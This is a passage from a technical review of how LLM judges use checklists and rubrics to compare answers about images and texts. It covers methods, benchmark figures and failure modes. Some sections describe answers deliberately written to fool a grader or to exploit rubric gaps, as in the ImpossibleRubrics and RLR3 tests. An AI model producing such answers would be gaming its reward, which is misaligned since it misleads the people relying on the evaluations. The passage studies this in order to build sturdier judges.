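MirageCheck accepts wrong answers at a rate 19.4 points lower than the next best method. The paper's breakdown by model gives slightly different averages and a reduction of 14.6 points, the figure in the abstract.

The improvement in balanced accuracy is much smaller, because MirageCheck also rejects more right answers. On the PMC-VQA dataset, the share of wrong answers accepted fell from 72.5% to 40.3%, while the share of right answers rejected rose from 14.8% to 31.4%. MirageCheck still raised balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 64.2%, whereas withdrawing the same number of acceptances at random lowered it to 55.3%, so strictness alone doesn't explain the gain. On MedXpert-QA, MirageCheck scored 51.8%, slightly below the plain check, and no method did much better than guessing.

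Hiding the answers accounts for only part of the benefit. When Jin and colleagues showed the model both answers during the Measure step, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose by 3.0 percentage points. Revealing the accepted answer during the Bind step added 1.1 points, which could be due to chance. Removing a whole step had a much larger effect. On the same dataset, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 53.0% to 72.4% without Contrast, and to 68.8% when either of the other two steps was removed. Asking a pointed question and making the verdict depend on the reply seem to matter more than hiding the answers.

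Comparing two answers also prevents a judge from accepting both when they contradict each other. Jin and colleagues had the model Phi-4 separately check each answer in 68 pairs of opposite yes-or-no answers, and it accepted both answers in 63 of the pairs.

MirageCheck used an average of 9.17 model calls per question on the two datasets where Jin and colleagues counted them. In a test on two datasets, it was right 54.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for a majority vote over nine plain checks, which uses about as many calls. These figures cover only the 1,103 of 2,400 cases in which every method returned a verdict.

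Jin and colleagues also fed the verdicts back to the model over five rounds so that it could revise its answers. With plain checks, accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With MirageCheck, it finished at 41.3%, so better checking prevented the decline but didn't improve the answers.

### MJ1: observing before judging

A judge can also do everything in one output and rely on the order of the steps. Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, built such a judge at the company Haize Labs. It works in five stages:

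1. It describes the images.
2. It lists the verifiable claims in each answer.
3. It marks each claim as consistent or inconsistent with its description.
4. It compares the answers on set criteria, such as accuracy, completeness and clarity.
5. It gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10. The two scores must differ.

The order matters because the image tends to influence a model's output less as that output grows longer. A judge that describes the image at the start can refer to that description later.

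MJ1's observations are less protected from the answers' influence than MirageCheck's, because both answers are already in the prompt when the judge describes the image. The judge also writes the description before it lists the claims, so the description may leave out the detail in dispute. If the description of the bus stop omits the route number, the judge has nothing to check "Route 14" against in the third stage.

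Kumar and colleagues started from Qwen3-VL-30B and used about 70,000 training pairs. Of these, 12,000 concerned generated images, 38,000 edited images, and 20,000 came from RLAIF-V. After fine-tuning on worked examples, the model went through GRPO with the reward

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{correct}} + R_{\text{consistency}}$$

The format reward is at most 0.2, and the other two are each 0 or 1. For the consistency reward, a program swaps the two answers, both in the prompt and throughout the judge's notes, and deletes stages 4 and 5. The judge then writes those stages again and earns the reward if it still prefers the same answer. Before Kumar and colleagues added this reward, the judge picked the first answer about twice as often as the second. Afterwards, it picked them nearly equally often.

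The consistency reward doesn't test whether the notes are true, because the judge keeps the same notes after the swap. If the judge wrote that a red fence is blue, it can favour the same wrong answer both times and still look consistent. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in principle produce a coherent account that has nothing to do with the image.

They evaluated MJ1 on the four parts of MMRB2. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

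| Part | Untrained model | MJ1 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 60.0 | 80.2 | 74.4 |
| Edited images | 59.5 | 78.1 | 74.9 |
| Mixed text and images | 57.3 | 73.5 | 76.4 |
| Visual reasoning | 57.3 | 76.4 | 79.5 |
| Mean | 58.5 | 77.0 | 76.3 |

MJ1 beats Gemini 3 Pro on average with only about 3 billion active parameters. But its lead comes from generated and edited images, which supplied most of its training pairs. It is 3.1 points behind on visual reasoning, the part closest to judging answers about images.

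Kumar and colleagues didn't train a comparison model without the five stages, so the 18.5-point rise over the untrained model doesn't show how much the stages help. They did test the five-stage prompt on the untrained model, with 500 samples each for edited images and visual reasoning. Accuracy was 66.2% on edited images, up from 62.4% with free-form reasoning, and 55.1% on visual reasoning, up from 53.4%. The second gain is eight or nine verdicts and could easily be chance.

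Another test suggests that the judge does use its notes. When Kumar and colleagues gave the untrained model an image from a different sample, its verdicts were less consistent than when they gave it a blank grey square. Notes describing the wrong scene contradict the claims, whereas notes made up for a blank image may happen to agree with them.

### Matching claims to facts, with or without a model

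A safer source of notes is a model that hasn't read the answers at all. *Grounding the Score* (2026) applies this idea to process reward models, which score the separate steps of a solution. Its method, Explicit Visual Premise Verification (EVPV), works as follows:

1. The model solving the problem lists the visual facts that its steps rely on.
2. A second model, the constraint extractor, draws a structured list of facts from the image.
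3. EVPV matches the solver's list against the extractor's and computes a reliability score.
4. A judge scores each step, and the reliability score controls how much of that reward the step keeps.

A well-argued step can lose credit if the solver misread the diagram. The extractor was trained on facts from a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, so it may have learned some of that model's misreadings.

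For two answers about one image, the extractor would need to run only once, and both sets of claims could be matched against the same facts. But it runs without information about where the answers disagree, so it may miss the relevant details, and a complete description can be very long. *PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compiled reference captions for 1,038 crowded or text-heavy images, with an average length of 770 words. A planner that is given the disagreement can request only the route number.

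Once the facts are in writing, code can do some of the comparing. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* describes one such method, RLR3, which grades single responses to questions with known answers. For a criterion that code can check, a language model extracts the relevant value from the response, such as a number, a time or a position in the image, and a program compares it with the correct value. For criteria that need interpretation, such as whether two phrases mean the same thing, a language model awards 0, 0.5 or 1.

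The extractor isn't given the correct value, because it might copy it. Neither model is given the image, because a model that has the image might work out the answer itself and credit the response for something it doesn't contain. Bind also works without the image.

The researchers tested these precautions on 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 deliberately bad ones. The table gives the share of bad responses that wrongly earned credit, in per cent:

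| Set-up | No final answer | Irrelevant | Plausible but wrong | Written to fool the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLR3 | 11.5 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| Image shown | 14.1 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
| Nothing hidden | 15.7 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
| No code | 15.1 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

On ordinary responses, all four set-ups were about 95% accurate. The precautions matter mostly in training, where a model can learn to produce more of the bad responses that earn credit.

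A pairwise judge could use the same division of labour. At the bus stop, the verifier reads "Route 14" from the sign, an extractor finds the route number in each answer, and a program compares them. The developer still has to choose the right comparison. An exact match suits a route number better than edit distance, which counts how many characters must change to turn one text into another. "Route 41" differs from "Route 14" in only two of eight characters, so it gets 75% similarity even though it would put the user on the wrong bus.

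Code adds nothing if the extractor model has already made the judgement, so RLR3 forbids criteria that work this way. For example, the extractor might return "true" for "the answer places the woman correctly", leaving the program only to confirm that the value is "true".

### Rules for combining the results

For item *k*, let *a* be 1 if answer A agrees with the evidence and 0 if it doesn't, and define *b* the same way for answer B. The simplest rule is the net count over all *K* items,

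$$N = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (a_k - b_k)$$

A positive total favours A, a negative one favours B, and zero is a tie. All items count equally, so an item about the colour of a coat matters as much as one about the number on a bus.

A weighted sum gives each item its own importance *w*:

$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k (a_k - b_k)$$

*MDMR-Bench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests models that combine several reference images into a new one. A judge answers yes-or-no questions about five qualities, and the researchers set the weight of each quality by hand. Composition and consistency with the references each count for 25% of the score, following the instructions and avoiding unrequested changes for 20% each, and image quality for 10%.

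A weighted rule can also punish falsehoods more than it rewards merits. The prompt for ranking captions in *RubiCap* (2026) asks for ratings from 0 to 10 and combines them as

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{accuracy} + \text{completeness} + \text{clarity}}{3} - 1.5 \times \text{hallucination}$$

A polished caption with three ratings of 9 and a hallucination rating of 4 scores 3.0, so it loses to a plainer one with three ratings of 6 and a hallucination rating of 1, which scores 4.5.

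Under any sum, however, enough small merits can outweigh a serious error. Wei and colleagues prevent this with a gate. Their benchmark has 4,053 "must-right" items on essential facts and 6,665 "easy-wrong" items on details that models often miss, or about four and six per image. If *m* is 1 for each must-right item that a caption satisfies, and *e* is 1 for each easy-wrong item, the score is

$$G = \prod_{i=1}^{n_m} m_i, \qquad S = G \cdot \frac{1}{n_e} \sum_{i=1}^{n_e} e_i$$

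where the two *n*'s are the numbers of items of each kind. One failed must-right item makes *G* zero, and with it the whole score. A caption that satisfies nine of ten items would get 0.9 from a plain average, but 0 from the gate if the tenth item is essential. Wei and colleagues report that the gated score matches human judgement better than conventional caption benchmarks do. It is severe. The best model scored 70.1%, and GPT-4o scored 12.6%.

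RLR3 uses a more lenient gate. It computes a weighted sum over all the items and sets that sum to zero if any essential item scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential items receive only partial credit. Essential items also count towards the sum, which matters when a judge has to compare two flawed answers.

### Ties and abstentions

A judge should call a tie when it has checked the items and found that the answers did equally well. It should abstain when it couldn't check enough items to compare the answers.

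If the sign at the bus stop is too blurred to read, the item on the route number should count for neither answer. But if nothing in the picture shows where the woman is going, that counts against the answer that names the airport as her destination. If the evidence contradicts both answers on an essential item, neither should win.

How to handle a tie or an abstention depends on how the verdict will be used. A developer collecting pairs for DPO can discard both, since a pair without a clear winner is of little use for training. VL-RewardBench has a winner for every pair, so abstaining there can only lose points, and a judge might as well fall back on a direct verdict. MJ1 prevents ties by forbidding equal scores, but a judge trained that way has to pick a winner even when two answers are equally good.

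### An example from start to finish

Suppose a user uploads a photo of a street and asks, "Is the café open, and who is outside?" Answer A is "The café is closed. Two people are sitting outside, and a cyclist in a yellow helmet is riding past." Answer B is "The café is open. Three people are sitting outside, and a cyclist in a white helmet is riding past."

Both answers mention a passing cyclist, so the planner drops that claim and writes three items. It marks the café item as essential because the user asked about the café first, and gives it a weight of 3. The other two each get a weight of 1. The verifier receives the photograph and the questions, but not the answers, and records its findings. A separate step then matches those findings to the answers, which it receives in random order.

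| Item | Evidence | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What text is on the sign in the café door? | "OPEN" | wrong | right |
| How many people are sitting outside? | two | right | wrong |
| What colour is the cyclist's helmet? | yellow | right | wrong |

The same results lead to different verdicts under different rules:

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net count | 2 | 1 | A |
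| Weighted sum | 2 | 3 | B |
| Gate from PerceptionRubrics | 0 | 0 | tie |
| Gate from RLR3 | 0 | 3 | B |

The PerceptionRubrics gate gives a tie because A fails the essential item, while B passes it but fails the other two. That gate was designed to score one caption at a time. Under RLR3's gate, B keeps its credit for the essential item.

B is the sensible verdict for someone who wants a coffee. But B is still a poor answer because two of its three claims are wrong, and a developer might prefer to leave this pair out of the training data. If the user had asked only for a description of the scene, the judge would have little reason to put the café first, and A would win two to one.

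### How item errors become wrong verdicts

The example assumes that the verifier read the photograph correctly, but real verifiers make mistakes. Zheng and colleagues measured how often their judges agreed with people on individual checklist items. Five annotators answered the items for 800 generated images, which gave 5,924 majority decisions. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with 85.3% of them, GPT-5.4 with 85.4%, Doubao 1.8 with 84.9% and the open Qwen3-VL-32B with 80.0%.

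Badly written items can't explain most of the disagreement. In a separate audit of 2,962 items, people found only 37 that were incorrect, ambiguous or unanswerable. But Gemini's Cohen's kappa was 0.642, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 59% of the items.

An item accuracy of 0.85 is therefore a reasonable figure for illustration, although it comes from generated images and could be higher or lower for answers about photographs. Suppose there are three items, the better answer is right on all of them and the other answer is wrong. The verifier gets each item right with probability *p* = 0.85, and a mistake favours the wrong answer. If its mistakes are independent, a majority of the items points to the better answer with probability

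$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 0.614 + 0.325 = 0.939$$

Three fallible checks are then much better than one. But if the verifier always gets either all three items right or all three wrong, the probability stays at 0.85, so the two extra items add nothing.

Suppose instead that only one item really separates the answers, and the other two favour either answer at random. The two random items both favour the better answer a quarter of the time, cancel out half of the time, and both favour the worse answer in the remaining quarter. The verdict is right with probability

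$$0.25 + 0.5 \times 0.85 = 0.675$$

The judge would have done better with only the good item, at 0.85. An irrelevant item does no harm if both answers pass it or both fail it. Items do harm when they favour one answer for no good reason.

| Three items, majority vote | Right verdicts |
|---|---|
| All discriminating, independent errors | 93.9% |
| All discriminating, errors shared half of the time | 89.5% |
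| All discriminating, errors always shared | 85.0% |
| One discriminating, two coin flips | 67.5% |

Real errors are probably somewhere between independent and fully shared. One model usually checks every item, and a dark or blurred photograph makes all of them harder to check. If the model mistakes a shop for the café, it may get both the sign and the number of people wrong. Running each check in a fresh context prevents only the errors that spread from one reply to the next.

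Open questions work slightly better than this arithmetic suggests. If the helmet is yellow and the verifier identifies it as green, this matches neither answer and the item is dropped. The mistake helps the worse answer only if the verifier identifies the helmet as white, as that answer does.

The margin shows how far to trust a verdict. With independent errors and no prior reason to favour either answer, a lead of *n* items makes the leading answer the better one with probability

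$$\frac{p^n}{p^n + (1-p)^n}$$

For *p* = 0.85, the probability that the verdict is correct is 0.85 for a lead of one and 0.995 for a lead of three, so a 2–1 result is no more reliable than a single check. A judge that abstained on 2–1 results would decide 62% of these pairs and get 99.5% of those right, which would suit a developer who has more pairs than they need.

With a gate, one misread essential item can decide the verdict, even if every other item is checked correctly. With four essential items, each checked with an accuracy of 0.85, a flawless caption would pass the gate only 52% of the time. At an accuracy of 0.99, it would pass 96% of the time. A strict gate therefore needs either very few essential items or a much more accurate verifier than those in MDMR-Bench.

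## How a checklist misleads the judge

If the checklist is bad, the verifier can get every check right and still name the wrong winner, because the rule for combining results can only use the items it receives. The planner may have asked about something that isn't in the picture, tested only one answer's claims, or left out the fact that matters most.

### How far a bad checklist lowers accuracy

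In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara measured how much rubrics harm text-only judges. They trained two 8-billion-parameter language models, Tulu3 and Qwen3, to choose between two responses, and tested them on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse response is the more polished one. The untrained versions of these models wrote the rubrics, each a short explanation followed by yes-or-no questions. Most rubrics barely changed the judge's confidence in the right response.

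To find out whether the judges were simply ignoring the rubrics, Kawabata and Sugawara sampled five rubrics for each pair and had GPT-5 rate them from 1 to 5. They kept 300 pairs that had at least one good rubric (4 or 5) and one bad one (1 or 2). The figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Rubric | Tulu3 judge | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 61.0 |
| Random | 48.3 | 62.4 |
| Good | 58.5 | 74.7 |
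| Bad | 39.6 | 49.3 |

With bad rubrics, the two judges scored 11 and 12 points lower than with no rubric. The test design accounts for part of the gap between good and bad rubrics, because GPT-5 rated rubrics partly on how well they separated the preferred response from the rejected one. A rubric that favoured the wrong response was therefore likely to get a low rating. The figures show how much a rubric can affect a judge's decisions, but not how often ordinary rubrics have that effect.

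The result probably carries over to images. An image judge in *Rationale Matters* lost 17 points when it used rubrics from a weaker model, which suggests that judges follow a checklist just as readily when they also have a photograph to consult.

Even a sound rubric can do harm if a poor answer happens to suit it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, had six language models score 1,056 pairs of text responses, with and without a reference answer or a rubric. They then had GPT-4o mini alter the weaker response in each pair to suit the reference or the rubric, which themselves stayed the same. The table gives the change in accuracy from adding each aid, in percentage points, as a range over the six judges:

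| Aid | Ordinary pairs | Weaker response altered |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | +0.6 to +4.7 | −4.5 to −0.2 |
| Rubric | −0.3 to +3.3 | −2.2 to −0.1 |

Both aids usually improved judging on ordinary pairs but always worsened it on altered ones. The rubric, however, caused little of the drop. Without any aid, DeepSeek-V3 scored 69.2% on the ordinary pairs and 67.2% on those altered to suit the rubric. Adding the rubric lowered its score on the altered pairs by only another 0.9 points.

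A disagreement checklist is harder to exploit in this way because the planner writes it after both answers exist. The effect could still carry over to images if a model in training learned what kinds of items the planner tends to write and shaped its answers to pass them.

### Items about things that aren't there

Suppose a user asks, "What colour is the bicycle?" about a photograph with no bicycle in it. Answer A is "The bicycle is red", and answer B is "There is no bicycle in the picture." The planner may copy the question into the checklist without checking whether there is a bicycle. If the verifier then replies "red", the judge picks answer A, which is wrong.

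A checklist can mislead the judge even when the user's question is fair. Suppose one answer mentions a red bicycle and the other a blue one. A planner that drops every shared claim will drop the bicycle, and the checklist will cover only its colour. If the image contains no bicycle, both answers are equally wrong, but the judge may still pick a winner. A planner should therefore keep a shared claim when another checklist item depends on it.

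Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, studied a text version of this problem. Each of their 169 tasks supplies a few documents and presses for a conclusion that the documents don't support. In 25 tasks, the question rests on a false premise. The rest involve other obstacles, such as missing evidence or conflicting sources. An honest answer has to point out the obstacle. The test has four steps:

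1. A model writes a rubric from the question and the documents.
2. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score well on it.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores that answer and an honest one against the rubric.
4. Opus 5 checks the designed answer against a list of the claims that the documents permit and rule out.

The rubric fails if the designed answer breaks those rules and still scores at least as high as the honest one. Across 150 tasks, the eleven models that wrote rubrics had failure rates from 8% to 26%. In one task, the user demands a single probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the documents report no prevention trials. One item in Claude Sonnet's rubric gave full credit for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials proved that the drug never works. The answer that gave this figure scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

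The failure rate depends heavily on which model does the final check. For one fixed set of 45 rubrics and designed answers, it was 33% with Opus 5 as the checker, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The test is harsher than ordinary judging, where nobody writes an answer to beat the checklist. Reinforcement learning is closer to the test, because it rewards any answer that scores well.

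Qin and colleagues also tried telling the rubric writers to reward faithful handling of the evidence. On the 45 hardest tasks, the failure rate fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Only Sonnet's improvement was statistically significant, without correcting for the three comparisons. Rubrics based on the list of permitted claims never failed on those tasks.

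These failures would also occur with photographs if planners accept false premises about them as easily as they do about documents. A simple safeguard is to check first whether the photograph shows a bicycle, and to check the bicycle's colour only if it does.

### Items whose wording predicts the result

A verifier can also judge by an item's wording and pay little attention to the evidence. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in Qwen2.5-7B, a text judge that marked medical and research answers against rubric items. They trained a small classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the item, without the question or the answer. It did better than chance, with some scores above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, even after they allowed for the unequal numbers of passes and fails.

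A judge that fails more answers on one checklist item than on another isn't necessarily at fault. An item that requires the name and exact dose of a drug will fail more answers than one that requires politeness, whoever does the judging. Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran two further tests in which the correct verdict should change. In the first, another model wrote one answer to satisfy an item and one to violate it. The judge changed its verdict in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. In the second, they kept the answer and reversed the meaning of the item. The judge changed its verdict 16.8% of the time for answers by one model and 32.2% for answers by another.

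Some of these failures may be due to badly constructed pairs, because a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the reversals and people checked them only qualitatively. The judge is also small and fairly old.

A developer could run the same kind of test on images by editing a photograph to turn a green coat blue and checking whether the verifier's reply changes. The finding would carry over if the verifier relied more on what it had learned about coats in general than on the photograph. Zou and colleagues measured only a small loss of accuracy when they removed the image, which makes this plausible for some judges.

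### Gaps in the list

A checklist can mislead the judge if it tests only one answer's claims, even when its items are neutral and the checks are accurate. Suppose a photograph shows a kitchen with a kettle on the stove and no animals. Both answers mention the kettle, but A adds a cat asleep on a chair and B adds a dog under the table. If the planner writes only "Is there a dog under the table?", the verifier will correctly reply that there isn't, and B will lose to A, which is just as wrong.

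The effect grows with the number of items. If each claim has a 20% chance of being false, an answer with four tested claims fails at least one item 59% of the time, while an answer with no tested claims never fails. One remedy is to run the planner twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and combine the lists. A program can also count how many items test each answer's claims, although an answer that makes more claims will need more items.

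Another remedy is to hide the answers from the planner. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), a text method, shows the rubric writer only the instruction, so it can't select items to suit one response. The rubric writer keeps requirements that every acceptable response must meet, even those that don't distinguish between any two responses. Like other direct generators, it would work for images only when the question reveals what to check, as in "How many people are in the picture?"

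A checklist can be fair to both answers and still omit the fact that decides between them. Suppose a user uploads a picture of a street and asks, "Can I park here today?" One answer says yes and the other says no, and both describe the street at length. If the planner's checklist covers the parked cars and the road markings but not the small print on the sign, every item can be accurate without showing which answer is right.

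*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of checklist omissions in a text task. An AI agent writes a report on the security weaknesses of a cloud system, and a judge marks it against a checklist and a full inventory of the system. A report passes only if it satisfies every checklist item. With two hand-written items, the judge caught 52% of flawed reports. With four it caught 74%, and with six it caught all of them. It passed 95.8% of correct reports with all three checklists.

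A judge can also be misled without a checklist. Claude Sonnet 5.5, asked for a direct verdict, passed every report that left out a real weakness. But a checklist can draw the judge's attention away from whatever it omits. When Li, Wang and colleagues altered pieces of creative writing to exploit gaps in a rubric, judges raised their scores markedly in 15% to 29% of cases, depending on the judge, compared with 4% to 19% for unaltered pieces.

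An open item can cover facts the planner didn't foresee. Asgari and colleagues showed a model 36 reports labeled pass or fail, and the model added an item requiring the report to mention every other real weakness in the inventory. With this item, the judge caught all the reports that omitted a weakness nobody had planted, while it caught none of them with the original hand-written checklist. An open item would be less reliable for a photograph, which comes without an inventory of everything that matters in it, so the verifier would have to notice details like the small print on the parking sign for itself.

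### The planner's own misreading

Suppose a scoreboard shows 3–1, but the planner misreads it as 8–1 and writes the item "Does the answer give the score as 8–1?" The verifier may then fail the correct answer without looking at the scoreboard. The ivermectin rubric similarly turned a mistaken inference into a marking rule.

A misreading can also affect an open question. If the planner misidentifies the woman on the left as a man, it may generate the question "What is the man holding?" The verifier may then describe what somebody else is holding.

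*V-Rubrics* requires items about the image's content to refer to evidence that can be checked in the image. Every item must also be self-contained, so that the verifier can mark a response without inferring the standard from a reference answer. This makes marking simpler, but the verifier has less reason to question a stated target that is wrong, so open questions are safer.

Using a different model as the verifier should help too, since Jin and colleagues found that models accept their own mistakes on medical images more readily than other models do. It won't help if both models tend to miss the same detail.

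Having the planner review its own list is unlikely to expose the error. Asgari and colleagues tried this in their text task. Their initial model-written checklist passed only 5.6% of correct reports because it required extras such as advice on repairs. The model wrote 72 test reports with intended verdicts, and the judge matched at least 71 of those verdicts in every round of revision. The checklist still passed only 5.6% of correct reports, because the tests included the same unnecessary requirements. A single revision using the 36 labelled reports raised the pass rate to between 80.6% and 83.3%.

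For images, human preferences could serve as the labels, but they would have to identify the detail the planner misread, and a label that marks only the winner may not do that.

### Trivial items against one serious error

Suppose a user photographs a packet of biscuits and asks whether they contain nuts. The label lists almonds. Answer A is "No. The packet is green, weighs 200 grams and has a bear on the front." Answer B is "Yes, almonds. The packet is blue, weighs 250 grams and has a dog on the front." If A describes the packet correctly, it makes three correct claims to B's one and wins on a net count, even though its wrong answer about nuts could put someone with an allergy in hospital.

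Researchers have proposed several ways to prevent this. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends weighting factual correctness more heavily than matters such as style. That isn't enough here, because all four items are factual. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* separates hard rules, which a response must not break, from qualities it can have to varying degrees. Both methods are for text, but *V-Rubrics* applies the same idea to images by giving central criteria more weight. A planner using any of these methods still has to recognise that the almonds are what the user cares about.

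Overlapping items make this worse, since two questions about the packet's colour would give A two points for one fact. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) includes guidance against penalizing the same error more than once. An image planner can follow it by merging items that depend on the same detail.

If an answer must pass every item, as with a strict gate, a trivial one can outvote all the rest. Asgari and colleagues observed this on RAGTruth, a set of AI answers and summaries in which people marked statements that the source text didn't support. These are the percentages with Sonnet 5.5 as the judge:

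| Checklist | Faithful responses passed | Unfaithful responses caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6 | 88.1 |
| 3 items | 77.5 | 92.5 |
| 6 items | 55.6 | 96.2 |
| 10 items | 41.2 | 95.0 |

Lengthening the checklist from three items to ten nearly halved the share of faithful responses that passed and caught only a few more unfaithful ones. Many of the extra failures came from an item that forbade conclusions beyond what the source directly supports, although annotators accepted light inference. In the security task, the share of correct reports that passed the model-written checklist rose from 5.6% to 69.4% when one failed item was allowed.

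In these experiments, the judge scored one text at a time. When a judge compares two answers about an image, overly strict items would distort the result only if one answer fails them more often, for instance because it explains more.

### Items that affect one another

Checking a whole list in one pass saves time, but one reply can influence the next. If a verifier has just labeled a photograph as showing rain, it may be more likely to label a dark shape in it as an umbrella.

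*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measures this effect in text judges. The researchers had each model check items one at a time and then all together. They also changed the number of items, shuffled their order and added irrelevant ones. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 88.7% of items whether it checked them separately or together. Every verdict matched on only 36% of its lists, but a single changed verdict makes even a long list count as inconsistent. Repeated runs with the same list agreed at least 98% of the time, so random variation explains little of the difference.

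Their remedy, Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment (SARA), uses the model's separate checks to train its joint ones:

1. The model being trained checks the whole list and writes an analysis of each item.
2. A slowly updated copy of the model processes each analysis with only that item in its prompt.
3. Training brings the first model's token probabilities closer to the copy's, so that the other items have less influence.

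A second part of the training objective preserves the format of the verdicts. During training, the researchers also shuffle the items and sometimes add irrelevant ones. The table gives the percentage of items that get the same verdict when checked together and separately, before and after training. ResearchQA is a set of scientific questions.

| Judge | HealthBench | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.3 → 83.0 | 71.1 → 85.3 |
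| Qwen3-8B | 81.9 → 87.4 | 77.4 → 91.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4 → 90.3 | 76.8 → 90.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7 → 88.1 | 72.0 → 88.0 |

SARA made every judge more consistent except Qwen3-32B on HealthBench. For Qwen3-14B on ResearchQA, ordinary fine-tuning on the separate verdicts worked about as well as SARA, with 90.9% agreement, but it changed the model's separate verdicts more. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, because a verifier that misreads a sign when it checks that item alone would learn to misread it in the full list too.

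Asgari and colleagues found much less interference. Putting the same item in a shorter or longer checklist changed 2.1% to 3.5% of replies, while rerunning the same checklist changed 0% to 3.2%. They used newer Claude models and a different task, and either could explain the difference. Interference would matter for images if the verifier behaves more like the Qwen and Llama judges. A developer can find out by testing a sample of items in both shorter and longer checklists.

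Long lists have other drawbacks. Li, Wang and colleagues found that text judges tended to give similar marks on different criteria, even when a response was weaker on some of them. When they had a judge assess role-play dialogues on many criteria at once, it found at most about 15 problems, even in samples with 20. Checking each criterion separately removed the limit but produced one or two false alarms when there were no problems to find. With an image checklist, similar false alarms could decide a close comparison.

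### Tracing a verdict to its items

When a checklist leads to bad verdicts, a developer needs to know which items are responsible. Asgari and colleagues use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the parts that produced it. The method adds the parts one by one, records how much each changes the result, and averages each part's changes over every possible order.

If a text must pass every item, the calculation is simple. The text fails as soon as the first failed item joins the list, and each failed item is equally likely to come first. For text *i*, let *F* with subscript *i* be the set of failed items. The share of item *j* is then

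$$\phi_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1/|F_i| & \text{if } j \in F_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For flawed texts, the shares add up to an item's credit. For correct texts, they add up to its blame. Suppose a checklist for descriptions of a bus stop has items on the sign, the coat and the weather:

| Description | Failed items | Credit or blame |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | sign | sign: 1 credit |
| Flawed | sign, coat | sign and coat: ½ credit each |
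| Correct | weather | weather: 1 blame |

The sign item has a total credit of 1.5 and is the only item to catch the first description, so the developer should keep it. The weather item rejects a good description and catches nothing, so the developer should remove it. Deleting the coat item would change no verdict in this sample, but the item might still catch an error in another description.

Asgari and colleagues used these figures to find out why checklists get worse when models revise them. Over 12 series of revisions, models deleted 186 items. Of these, 78 had been the only item to catch some flawed report, and only two had been assigned any blame. Claude Opus 5.5 deleted the useful open item about other weaknesses from nearly every system's checklist, once calling it vague. In the two series where it could revise that checklist freely, the share of unforeseen omissions caught fell from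 100% to 25.0% in one and 8.3% in the other.

The most reliable safeguard prevents the deletion of any item that catches something no other item catches, blocks new items that are blamed for errors, and freezes items that came from people or labelled examples. It kept nine of ten deteriorating checklists within 5 points of their original quality. All the judges and revisers were Claude models, and the security systems were synthetic.

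The formula applies to texts that must pass every item, so it doesn't fit a comparison of two answers. Under a weighted sum, each item contributes its own term to the margin. For the biscuits, with equal weights, the items about the packet add 3 to answer A's margin and the item about nuts subtracts 1, which is why A won despite being wrong. As with learned weights, a developer could collect these figures over many pairs only for kinds of item, such as counts or text on signs. That would be useful if items of the same kind tend to fail in the same way.

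### Teaching the verifier to reject a checklist

*C2* uses only text pairs with a known winner to train the planner to write better rubrics and the verifier to set bad ones aside.

The first step is to find out which rubrics help. For each pair, an untrained model writes 16 rubrics. The same model then judges the pair without a rubric and with each of the 16. Its margin with rubric *r* is

$$m(r) = \log p(\text{right} \mid r) - \log p(\text{wrong} \mid r)$$

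where *p* is the probability it gives to each verdict. A positive margin means that it favours the right response. If *m* with subscript 0 is the margin without a rubric, then

$$\text{helpful: } m(r) > \max(0, m_0), \qquad \text{misleading: } m(r) < \min(0, m_0)$$

Suppose the model gives the right response a probability of 60% without a rubric. A rubric that raises this to 80% is helpful, and one that lowers it to 30% is misleading. One that lowers it to 55% is neither, because the verdict is still right. Kawabata and Sugawara keep the most helpful and the most misleading rubric for each pair. If either kind is missing, they try again, and they discard the pair if it is still missing. Of 5,000 pairs, 4,903 remained for Tulu3 and 4,648 for Qwen3.

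DPO trains the planner on these examples, with the helpful rubric as the preferred output and the misleading one as the rejected output. GRPO trains the verifier on pairs that come with a helpful rubric, a misleading rubric or no rubric. When there is a rubric, the verifier must label it helpful or misleading before giving a verdict. The verdict accounts for 60% of the reward, the label for 30% and the format for 10%.

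In use, the verifier follows a rubric that it labels helpful. Otherwise it discards the rubric and judges the pair again without one. These are the average accuracies on four text benchmarks, in per cent:

| Method | Tulu3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained judge, no rubric | 55.0 | 74.7 |
| Trained judge, self-written rubric | 52.8 | 75.6 |
| C2 | 58.3 | 78.5 |
| Trained judge, rubric from Qwen3-32B | 70.4 | 78.4 |

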